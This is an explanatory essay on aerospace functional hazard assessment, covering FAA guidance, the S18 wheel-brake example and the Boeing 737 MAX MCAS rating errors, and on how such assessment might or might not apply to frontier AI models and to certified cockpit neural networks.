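# Functional hazard assessment from aerospace and AI models that have no defined intended function

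## How aerospace assesses hazards by function before anything is built

Functional hazard assessment (FHA) is a safety analysis that aircraft makers do at the very start of a design, and they can do it before choosing any equipment or writing any software. Analysts list the functions the aircraft has to perform, ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and grade each failure by the harm it could cause. The grades determine how rare each kind of failure has to be and how much care engineers must take with the equipment involved.

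In the United States, manufacturers use the method to show compliance with 14 CFR 25.1309, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation on the systems of large transport aircraft. The FAA's current guidance on the regulation is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its aircraft complies. For the detailed procedure, the industry uses ARP4761, a recommended practice that the engineering society SAE International published in 1996 and revised as ARP4761A in December 2023.

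For early aircraft, regulators checked each system against specific requirements or asked whether the aircraft could survive any single fault. Designers then added more functions whose loss could be fatal, the equipment grew more complex, and the systems began to affect one another. The FAA first attached numerical probabilities to failures in September 1982, to keep catastrophic accidents from becoming more likely as the number of safety-critical systems grew.

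Developers of large AI models also want to know what could go wrong with a model before they train it. But a general-purpose model doesn't have a purpose that anyone can state in a sentence, at least not in the way an aircraft brake does. Whether functional hazard assessment could work for such a model depends on how much the method relies on its list of functions.

### From a list of functions to a severity class

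The list of functions for a whole aircraft is short and general. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes the S18, a hypothetical twin-engine jet for 300 to 350 passengers, whose systems have nine basic functions. These include control in the air, control on the ground, structural integrity, generating power and accommodating the people on board. Analysts break each function down until they reach something that a single system can do. Control on the ground, for example, includes slowing the aircraft, which requires a primary stopping force that the wheel brakes supply. The brakes have four functions of their own: slowing the aircraft, steering it by braking one side harder than the other, stopping the main wheels from spinning when the landing gear retracts, and holding a parked aircraft still. Each of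 these is an intended function, something that the equipment's makers have declared it will do, and every later step refers back to one.

The analysts then consider each function in each phase of flight. A brake failure has no immediate effect in cruise, but at touchdown it can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. For each function and phase, they ask how the function could go wrong. It could be lost completely or partly, or it could malfunction, as when brakes come on without anyone pressing a pedal or grip on only one side. They also ask whether the crew would know about the failure, which often matters as much as the failure itself.

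Each answer to these questions is a failure condition, which describes an effect on the aircraft and on the people in and around it. One example is "loss of all wheel braking on landing." A burst hydraulic line is one possible cause, which engineers consider at a later stage.

Tracing the effects of a failure takes considerable judgement. The FAA asks analysts to consider effects on the aircraft, the flight crew, the passengers and cabin crew, and other people such as mechanics. It also asks them to weigh circumstances that could make the effects worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, or reduce them, such as a second system that does the same job or a crew that notices the problem and knows what to do. If analysts take credit for the crew's response, they must also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. The FAA does not think it is currently feasible to put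 probabilities on crew error, so this part of the analysis is qualitative. Analysts must examine functions both individually and together, because failure conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

Analysts finish by assigning each failure condition one of five severity classes and recording the assessment in a table. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues describe the process as primarily expert-driven. They also note that ARP4761A specifies what the table must contain and gives examples, but offers very little guidance on how to identify the functions. This gap probably does limited harm for conventional airliners, because engineers have built aircraft with much the same functions for decades and can draw on service experience.

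In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) raise a more general concern about relying on the people in the room. They imagine a safety meeting before a flight trial where a junior engineer suspects that the pilot has too many tasks to handle but keeps quiet, unsure whether this counts as a safety matter. They argue that existing techniques tend to ignore what the team does not know that it does not know. They propose a reference list of known causes, from fatigue to corrosion, against which a team can check its thinking, but warn against relying on it too heavily because it cannot be assumed to be complete either.

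### What a severity class demands

Each class has a limit on how often the failure condition may occur and a development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for the rigour developers must apply. The effects and limits below are the FAA's, slightly shortened, and the letters come from the industry's development standards.

| Severity class | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
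|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers; no extra work for the flight crew | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
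| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probabilities are averages over a whole fleet. The analyst divides the number of times the condition is expected to occur during the working life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 10⁸ hours. A major failure condition right at its limit would then occur about 1,000 times and a hazardous one about 10 times. A catastrophic one would have roughly a one in ten chance of ever occurring. The limit applies to each condition separately, so a hundred catastrophic conditions all at the limit would add up to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

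The hazardous and catastrophic classes are harder to tell apart than the hundredfold difference between their limits suggests. The FAA classes a condition as hazardous if it could fatally injure a "relatively small number" of people, and as catastrophic if it could cause multiple fatalities. In a safety assessment, it counts two deaths as multiple fatalities, so someone has to judge which class fits a condition that could kill only a few people.

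A catastrophic condition must be sufficiently improbable, and no single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail during any one flight, and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if two hydraulic lines run side by side past the same tyre, and a tyre burst could cut both, losing both lines would count as a single failure.

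This pushes designers towards backups, but a backup can fail and go unnoticed for months. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and otherwise to limit them. One accepted way to limit them is to keep the probability that a hidden failure is present to no more than 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophic condition takes two failures and the hidden one is present with probability 10⁻³, the other may occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the other failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour instead, the probability of the hidden one has to be no more than about 10⁻⁴.

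Probabilities suit parts that break or wear out, but they suit design mistakes much less well, because flawed software does the same wrong thing every time the same conditions arise. Engineers can find the mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but a complex, integrated system has too many states to test or even list. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the failure conditions, the more rigorous this work has to be. An autopilot function that could cause a catastrophe if it malfunctioned would call for level A, while a seat-back film player would normally be level E.

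### The wheel brakes of the S18

The S18's wheel brakes are something like the fruit fly of this field. A version of the example appears in ARP4761, and Joshi, Heimdahl and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Based Safety Analysis*, made a computer model of that one to try out automated analysis. A fuller version came out in 2011 as SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, and it is the one that Bozzano and colleagues examined. They pick out five of its safety requirements. Each pairs a failure condition with a limit, and the severity class in the last column below is an inference from that limit, read back through the FAA's scale. (A developer is free to set a stricter limit than the class requires, so the inference could overstate the severity.)

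| What goes wrong | When | Allowed probability per flight hour | Severity class implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking, with or without a warning to the crew | Landing or rejected takeoff | Extremely remote, about 10⁻⁷ or less | Hazardous |
| Uneven loss of braking between the two sides, together with loss of the rudder or nose-wheel steering | Landing or rejected takeoff | Extremely remote, about 10⁻⁷ or less | Hazardous |
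| Braking that nobody commanded, with all wheels locked | Takeoff roll, before V1 | Extremely remote, about 10⁻⁷ or less | Hazardous |
| Braking that nobody commanded, on all wheels | Takeoff roll, after V1 | Extremely improbable, about 10⁻⁹ or less | Catastrophic |
| Braking that nobody commanded on one wheel, without locking it, which nobody detects | Takeoff | Extremely improbable, about 10⁻⁹ or less | Catastrophic |

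V1 is the speed during takeoff after which the crew has to continue, because too little runway remains to stop. Almost the same malfunction appears twice, with limits a hundred times apart, because its effect depends on whether the aircraft has reached V1. If all the wheels lock before V1, the takeoff is over and the aircraft is probably damaged, but it still has room to stop. If the brakes come on after V1, the aircraft may be unable either to fly or to stop in time. The same hardware fault could cause both, so an analyst who listed functions without phases would have had to give them a single class.

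The last requirement sets a stricter limit for one dragging wheel than for eight locked ones, presumably because the drag is "undetected". A crew that feels all the wheels lock will abandon the takeoff, but a crew that notices nothing will keep accelerating as the brake heats up, and then retract the hot brake into the aircraft.

Warnings also matter when braking is lost, even though the S18 example sets the same limit with or without a warning. Pilots who learn in the air that they have no brakes can choose a longer runway and ask for fire engines to stand by, but without a warning they find out after touchdown. The FAA therefore treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in itself, rated major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic when the crew doesn't know about it, the combination of that failure and a failed warning must be extremely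 improbable.

Some requirements give the figure per flight instead of per hour. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson lists as a typical requirement that uncommanded braking of all wheels after V1 should occur less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ times per flight. For the S18, which can fly for about five hours, that would be the same 10⁻⁹ per hour. Leveson does not favor requirements in this form. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) compare a rival analysis of the brakes with the standard one and judge ARP4761 to be of limited effectiveness for modern, complex aircraft.

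### Why the assessment can come first

Analysts can write the five requirements before a design exists because none of them mentions a valve, a pump or a computer. According to the FAA, aircraft-level failure conditions do not depend on how the functions are implemented or on the architecture of the systems. For example, an S18 that cannot brake on landing is in the same danger whether a line has burst or a program has crashed.

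The hardware in the example changes three times, but the safety objectives stay the same. The first architecture has a single control computer and a single hydraulic circuit backed by an accumulator, which is a store of pressurised fluid. In Bozzano and colleagues' account, a preliminary safety assessment of this design adds two requirements. There must be at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure, and the computer must have two channels and more than one mode of braking. The second architecture has two computers and two circuits, a green one for normal use and a blue one that the pilots can operate mechanically with the pedals. The third replaces the two computers with a single two-channel computer, because a trade study found that cheaper and easier to install and maintain. The fourth moves the accumulator and adds a signal from the control system to one of the valves.

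That stability helps when someone checks the work. Bozzano and colleagues translated the requirements into formal logic, used software to test each architecture against them, and found that one flaw affected more of the architectures than SAE had reported. They could compare the designs only because all of them had to meet the same requirements.

Under ARP4761A, a sequence of assessments builds on the FHA. Analysts carry out an FHA for the aircraft, paired with a preliminary aircraft safety assessment, and then one for each system, paired with a preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA). *AADL Fault Modeling and Analysis Within an ARP4761 Safety Assessment* (Delange, Feiler and colleagues, 2014) explains how the work divides under the 1996 edition. In the PSSA, analysts work out how failures inside a proposed architecture could lead to the conditions identified in the FHA. They often use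 fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a system safety assessment, they then check that the design and its implementation meet the requirements. They also carry out common cause analyses to look for single events that could defeat several protections together, such as a bird strike or a bad batch of components.

Every later stage takes its targets from that first table. Mbaye and colleagues conclude that a poor FHA leads engineers to specify the wrong requirements, so the aircraft can be unsafe even after rigorous testing against those requirements. Testing would reveal a failure condition that nobody wrote down only by luck.

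Manufacturers do the FHA first, but the FAA expects them to update it as the design develops. SAE cautions that in a real programme, work on aircraft, systems and components often happens concurrently rather than in the order shown in the example. The FHA also depends partly on the design. Below the level of the whole aircraft, analysts look at how the systems work. An analyst who rates a condition as less severe because a backup will take over, or because the pilots will notice in time, is making an assumption that may later prove false.

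### What counts as a failure

The method needs a definition of failure, and the FAA's definition depends on the list of functions. It defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", whether it has stopped working or is working wrongly. Joshi and colleagues, who take their vocabulary from research on dependable computing, similarly define a failure as a departure from correct service, meaning service that implements the system's function. Neither definition can be applied without a statement of what the part or system is for.

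The FAA uses the word "error" for a wrong action by a pilot or mechanic, or for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error can cause a failure but does not count as one. The distinction matters most when a requirement is wrong, because a system that does exactly what its specification demands has not obviously failed. Engineers rely mainly on development assurance to catch such mistakes.

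Analysts assessing a failure condition must allow for external events, which the FAA says include gusts, icing, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but not "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Security has its own standards, and the FAA lists three of them, DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356, among its related documents. Keeping the subjects apart makes some sense, because an average rate per flight hour suits metal fatigue or weather much better than it suits a person who studies the aircraft and chooses when to attack. A high severity class may still lead designers to protect a function well, but the procedure does not require analysts to consider who might want to attack it.

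Besides failures of function, the FAA has analysts assess intrinsic hazards, which are dangers that equipment carries whatever its job. Batteries can overheat, pressure bottles can explode, and chemical containers can leak something toxic or corrosive. These events can injure someone without affecting the system's function, so the FAA tells analysts to examine the equipment directly, both in normal operation and after a failure. It takes a similar approach to passenger entertainment and in-flight telephones. The manufacturer has to show that the equipment won't start a fire, shock passengers or interfere with anything that matters to safety, but doesn't have to prove that it works. This approach works because the list of physical dangers is fairly short and engineers know it well.

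The FAA also exempts some systems from the usual analysis of failures and their outcomes. One is the brake system, which the teaching example used. A separate rule already requires that a single brake system failure no more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Failures under that rule are exempt partly because they could happen in such diverse circumstances that the FAA considers any structured estimate of their outcome or frequency indeterminate. Emergency lighting and escape slides are exempt for similar reasons. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to assign probabilities, and the FAA says it has not been able to define suitable scenarios. It instead requires this equipment to have particular design features or demonstrated reliability. So even in aviation, where everyone agrees on the functions, the procedure may not work when circumstances vary widely enough.

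### The empty first column

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and its developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they train a very large neural network on an enormous collection of documents and computer code to predict the next fragment of text, and often of other material too. They do not specify most of the abilities that result. The network learns to translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry because these abilities help with prediction. In post-training, the developers push the model towards the behaviour they want by giving it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people or other models prefer, and rewarding success at tasks that a program can check, such as repairing software until its tests pass. The developers' aims are easiest to see in post-training, although they also affect the choice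 of material for pretraining.

Nobody appears to have published an ARP4761 assessment of a frontier model. The FAA wrote its definitions for aircraft, so applying them to a model is an extrapolation. The first column of the assessment table lists functions, and the obvious entry for a model is something like "respond to the user's request". Loss of that function is easy to describe, since the service goes down and most people are merely annoyed. Malfunction is much harder, because a wrong answer might affect a piece of light verse or a drug dose, and its severity depends almost entirely on who asked and what they did next. If the analyst assigns the worst plausible class, every row becomes catastrophic and the classes no longer separate serious hazards from minor ones. Assigning the typical class instead would put the serious hazards under "no safety effect".

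The analysis handles deliberate misuse even less well. Suppose a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon. The model responded to the user's request, so under this entry the function has not failed. The harm also comes from an intentional act, which the FAA excludes from its external events. The analysis therefore leaves out one of the cases that developers worry about most. Treating it as an intrinsic hazard would include it, but someone would then need to list a model's dangers, as fire, explosion and toxic gas are listed for equipment.

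A narrower entry might work better. Developers set out to give models certain abilities, and they often know which ones well before training ends. One is agentic coding, in which a model plans a piece of software work, edits files, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. "Edit the files needed for the task" is much closer to "decelerate using wheel braking" than "respond to the user's request" is, and an analyst can ask what happens if the model edits the wrong files, or edits them when nobody asked. But the first column would still omit the many other things that a model trained to write software can do, whereas the makers of the S18's brakes could declare what the brakes would do and then build something that did little else.

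## The Boeing 737 MAX and a function that changed after its hazards were classified

Even a function that engineers can state in one sentence may change before the aircraft enters service. This happened with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing assessed its hazards in 2012, roughly quadrupled its authority over the aircraft in 2016, and kept the same severity class. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

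### What MCAS was meant to do

The 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their casings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Under certification rules, the control column must not get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot could then easily pull too hard. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash.

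MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots tilt the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means balancing it so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. MCAS tilted it to bring the nose down, which made the column feel heavier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened after the crashes, considered this a new use of the stabiliser that the regulations had never accounted for. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel said it believed that closer FAA scrutiny would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the hinged surfaces that the column moves. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker.

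Boeing designed the first version of MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn, in which the pilot keeps tightening a turn. It acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

### The same rating for a stronger function

Boeing carried out a preliminary FHA of MCAS in late 2012 and classed the loss of the function as minor. To assess malfunctions, pilots flew a full-motion simulator while the stabiliser moved without their command, once in a wind-up turn and once in level flight. KNKT concentrates on two of the resulting failure conditions, both of which Boeing rated major: uncommanded operation up to the limit of MCAS's authority, and uncommanded operation equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim.

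Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low Mach numbers (the Mach number is speed relative to the speed of sound) and let it move the stabiliser much further there. In the software, the extension meant adding low-speed values to a lookup table. The assessment before and after, as KNKT records it, looked like this:

| | Late 2012 | March 2016 |
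|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | High | High and low |
| Most it could move the stabiliser | 0.6° | 2.5° at low Mach, falling to 0.65° at high Mach |
| Uncommanded operation up to that limit | Major | Major |
| Uncommanded operation equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim | Major | Major |

Boeing looked at the ratings again. Pilots tried the new 2.5-degree limit at low speed in the simulator, and Boeing rated that case minor. Its engineers judged that the high-speed case was still the worst, and they kept its old rating because the limit there had barely changed. They did not have pilots fly the three-second case at low speed, because they reasoned that three seconds of movement would not reach the new limit and so must be less serious than the case already tested.

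Boeing's system safety assessment ended with Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high-speed operation. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing also left the low-speed extension out of its certification plans and its preliminary system safety assessment, so an FAA engineer reading them would have learned about a weaker system than the one on the aircraft.

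Another rating in the same assessment depended heavily on a single assumption. Boeing classed one MCAS failure condition as hazardous in the "operational flight envelope", and assumed that the probability of the aircraft being in that region of flight was 10⁻³. It multiplied this figure by the probability of the system failure to meet the requirement of no more than 10⁻⁷, so the failure itself could have a probability as high as 10⁻⁴. The panel believed that the 10⁻³ came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that the FAA had never meant it to be used this way.

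### Four seconds to respond

The major rating depended on four assumptions about how pilots would respond, which Boeing used for all its aircraft models. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded input and counter it with the normal controls, and that this would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve any heavy force on the column by retrimming the aircraft or changing its configuration, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

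"Immediately" seems to have meant within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and the panel observed that manufacturers seemed to use this total as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

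The wider authority made this assumption more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the original MCAS would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in a little over two seconds and stopped before the pilot was expected to respond. The 2016 version could keep moving the stabilizer for about nine seconds. The original limit had protected the aircraft if the pilot responded slowly, and Boeing had replaced much of that protection with reliance on the pilot reacting in time.

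In Boeing's simulator tests, pilots let MCAS run to its limit and beyond before they responded, and they could still recover using only the elevators. A single activation therefore seemed survivable even with a late response. But if the pilots used their trim switches and the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds. Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim after each one. A crew that reversed only 2 of every 2.5 degrees would be 2.5 degrees out of trim after five activations.

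The panel could not find a study that supported the four seconds. The three-second reaction time goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Test pilots have the further advantage of knowing which malfunction is coming. Even so, manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

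### What the crews faced

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a cause such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever had produced it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined this decision. Pilots in the tests saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. On the real aircraft, a false high angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed.

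A Lion Air crew faced all of this on 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash. Mechanics had just replaced the left sensor with one misaligned by about 21 degrees. The stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for roughly 96 minutes, until landing. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and handed over control, and then the nose began to drop. After three automatic trim movements, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain cut the electrical power to the stabiliser trim at 14:28:08, more than two minutes after radioing an urgency call. When he switched it back on, the trimming resumed almost at once, so he switched it off for good. The crew saved the aircraft, but even with a third pilot in the cockpit, they took far longer than four seconds to stop the automatic trimming.

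The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. He fully countered a second one, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then appear to have followed the runaway-stabiliser procedure and cut the power to the trim. They had to keep pulling on the column, and the trim wheel gets harder to turn by hand as speed and mistrim increase. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

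One crew cut the power late and survived, another never cut it, and a third cut it too early in the recovery. The NTSB found that none of the three behaved as Boeing had assumed.

### Which row was wrong

The main error in the assessment was rating "uncommanded MCAS operation up to its maximum authority" as "major". The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), in a passage quoted by AirInsight, argues that Boeing should have classed the condition as catastrophic. The NTSB disputes other parts of that report, including why the Ethiopian sensor failed, and concluded that something struck it, most likely a bird. But this dispute hardly affects the rating, since a bird strike and a badly fitted sensor both left MCAS acting on a false reading from one sensor.

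According to AirInsight, KNKT concluded that a major rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. In its review of the MAX after the crashes, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

Boeing's analysis of sensor failures covered only a worst case, in which one side's sensor is lost and the other side's is wrong. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it did not examine the case of a single wrong sensor, which looked milder but which MCAS had made much more dangerous. Analysts usually save effort by studying the worst case, and they understandably thought this one covered the rest.

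In that row, Boeing also counted the crew as a safeguard without checking that they could do the job. MCAS did not compare sensors and had no limit on its authority strict enough to contain a false activation, so the pilots were the main protection. Yet around the time of the 2016 change, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. Pilots had to recognise a malfunction in a system many had never heard of, amid alarms that the test had not included.

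### What changed afterwards

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 115 instructs the FAA to emphasise that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, and the time pilots take to respond to them. The FAA says it is carrying out this instruction in AC 25.1309-1B, which also has a chapter on modifications to aircraft the FAA has already certified.

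It replaced a version from June 1988, which Boeing had used for the MAX. An advisory group had recommended an update in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance".

Documentation is an improvement, because Boeing had kept its assumptions about pilots in internal coordination sheets, and the FAA received only a summary of the FHA. An assumed response time of four seconds is easier to challenge when a regulator can see it, but it could still be wrong. Members of the panel asked for response times that manufacturers had validated for each failure, with all its alarms, and the NTSB asked the FAA to develop tools for testing such assumptions. The circular's instruction to consider pilots who respond late or not at all probably does more to address the problem than documentation does.

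### Was the method at fault?

One defence of the existing standards is that Boeing and the FAA applied them badly, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review contains plenty of evidence for this. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, SAE's guidelines for developing aircraft and systems, but the review panel thought Boeing should have used the guidelines' section on modifications. Boeing never assessed MCAS as one complete function. Its own instructions required engineers to remove a hazard or design protection against it before relying on pilots, but they did not do so. To the panel, the FHA reports seemed to record a finished design instead of shaping it, and they reached the FAA too late to influence anything. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. It delegated certification work, eventually including the MCAS safety documents, to a Boeing organisation of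 about 1,500 people.

But some of the problems were in the standards themselves. Boeing's four assumptions were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance. Boeing and the FAA also followed the rule for certifying changed aircraft, which focuses on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the older 737, so they fell outside the review even though MCAS now depended on them. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB made its recommendations partly because manufacturers were still using the same process for other aircraft.

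Misapplication of the guidelines explains the outdated documents and the missing assessment of MCAS as a whole, but it doesn't explain the major rating nearly as well. Boeing reassessed the hazard after the 2016 change and again rated it major. A more careful team that ran the same simulator test on the same assumptions might well have done the same. Applying the guidelines better could have exposed the reliance on a single sensor, but someone would still have had to question the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

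Reassessment has to cover more than whether the old severity class still looks right. When Boeing widened MCAS, the function's name and most of its description stayed the same, but analysts needed to ask again what could trigger it, what else the pilots would see and hear when it went wrong, and whether the aircraft still had the protection that the 0.6-degree limit had given it. Even a narrow, named function needs a fresh hazard assessment each time its scope grows, and the same presumably applies to AI models, whose abilities grow during development.

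## A neural network with a defined function in the cockpit

MCAS was conventional software, and engineers could read every instruction in it. Aviation regulators are now dealing with software that does one fixed job in a way nobody can read. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the outputs match a collection of examples. Engineers don't choose the weights, and they can tell very little from them about what the network will do.

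Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, has agreed with the FAA on how one such network can meet the existing rules.

### Recommended Cruise Level

The most efficient altitude for an airliner changes during a flight, as the aircraft burns fuel and the winds vary. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilots. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Collins used a compact neural network for this in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. (Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.)

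The network is probably much easier to check because engineers can compare it against a conventional algorithm. They can run both programs on the same flight and measure how much their answers differ, so they have a definition of a correct answer that does not depend on the network.

The function is assigned DAL D, the level for minor failure conditions, because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides whether to follow them. A function with such low stakes was chosen so that Collins and the FAA could concentrate on what new evidence a neural network needs.

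The rows of an FHA for this function are easy to imagine. If no recommendation appears, the pilots choose an altitude themselves, as they would have anyway. If the recommendation is absurd, they ignore it. A recommendation that looks plausible but is somewhat wrong is more difficult, because the aircraft burns extra fuel until someone notices.

A wrong altitude on a screen does nothing until a pilot acts on it, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser by itself. The low rating depends on the pilot's role between the recommendation and the aircraft. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), the FAA's European counterpart, warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If Collins later let the autopilot follow the recommendations directly, analysts would have to classify the function again.

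### The evidence the FAA accepted

When existing guidance doesn't cover something new, the FAA can settle the question with the applicant in an issue paper for that case. Collins began the process with a white paper that described the network's architecture and its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work properly. The white paper also covered how Collins had collected and prepared the training data, which tools and settings it had used in training, and how the network's accuracy and reliability in tests compared with the requirements for the advisory function.

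The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations. An approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, records the method and applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network was only one piece of a larger program, but the FAA did not treat that as a reason to relax the usual rigour.

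In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described what it expects applicants to show about any trained model. Applicants should measure how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how large its errors are likely to be on new inputs, and how statistically confident they can be in those estimates. They should also measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and check that their data cover every valid input. The FAA calls the model's output "intended behaviour" when the input is inside the ODD and "unintended behaviour" when the input is outside it.

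This works well for a function like Recommended Cruise Level. The inputs are presumably a modest number of measurements, such as weight, temperature and wind, each with a known range, so engineers can check whether the data cover them. The network outputs only an altitude, so the worst malfunction is a bad altitude. Engineers can therefore list nearly everything the network could do wrong, even if they can't explain any of its parameters.

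### Why nobody can trace the weights

Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain that tracing shows both that the code fulfils every requirement and that there is no extra code.

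Suppose a program must never recommend an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling. In conventional software, a reviewer can find the line that compares the two altitudes. A neural network produces that behaviour through many weights together, and no single weight corresponds to the requirement. Networks often contain millions of weights, and different ones matter for different inputs. Training sets them from examples rather than from physics or a written requirement, so a developer tracing a weight back would have to trace the data as well.

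Testing also becomes less informative. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of the code, and this check can expose code that no requirement called for. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to deal with such problems. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a gap analysis of how and why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI.

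### A standard that is still a draft

The committee is writing a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the constituent as a single entity for assurance.

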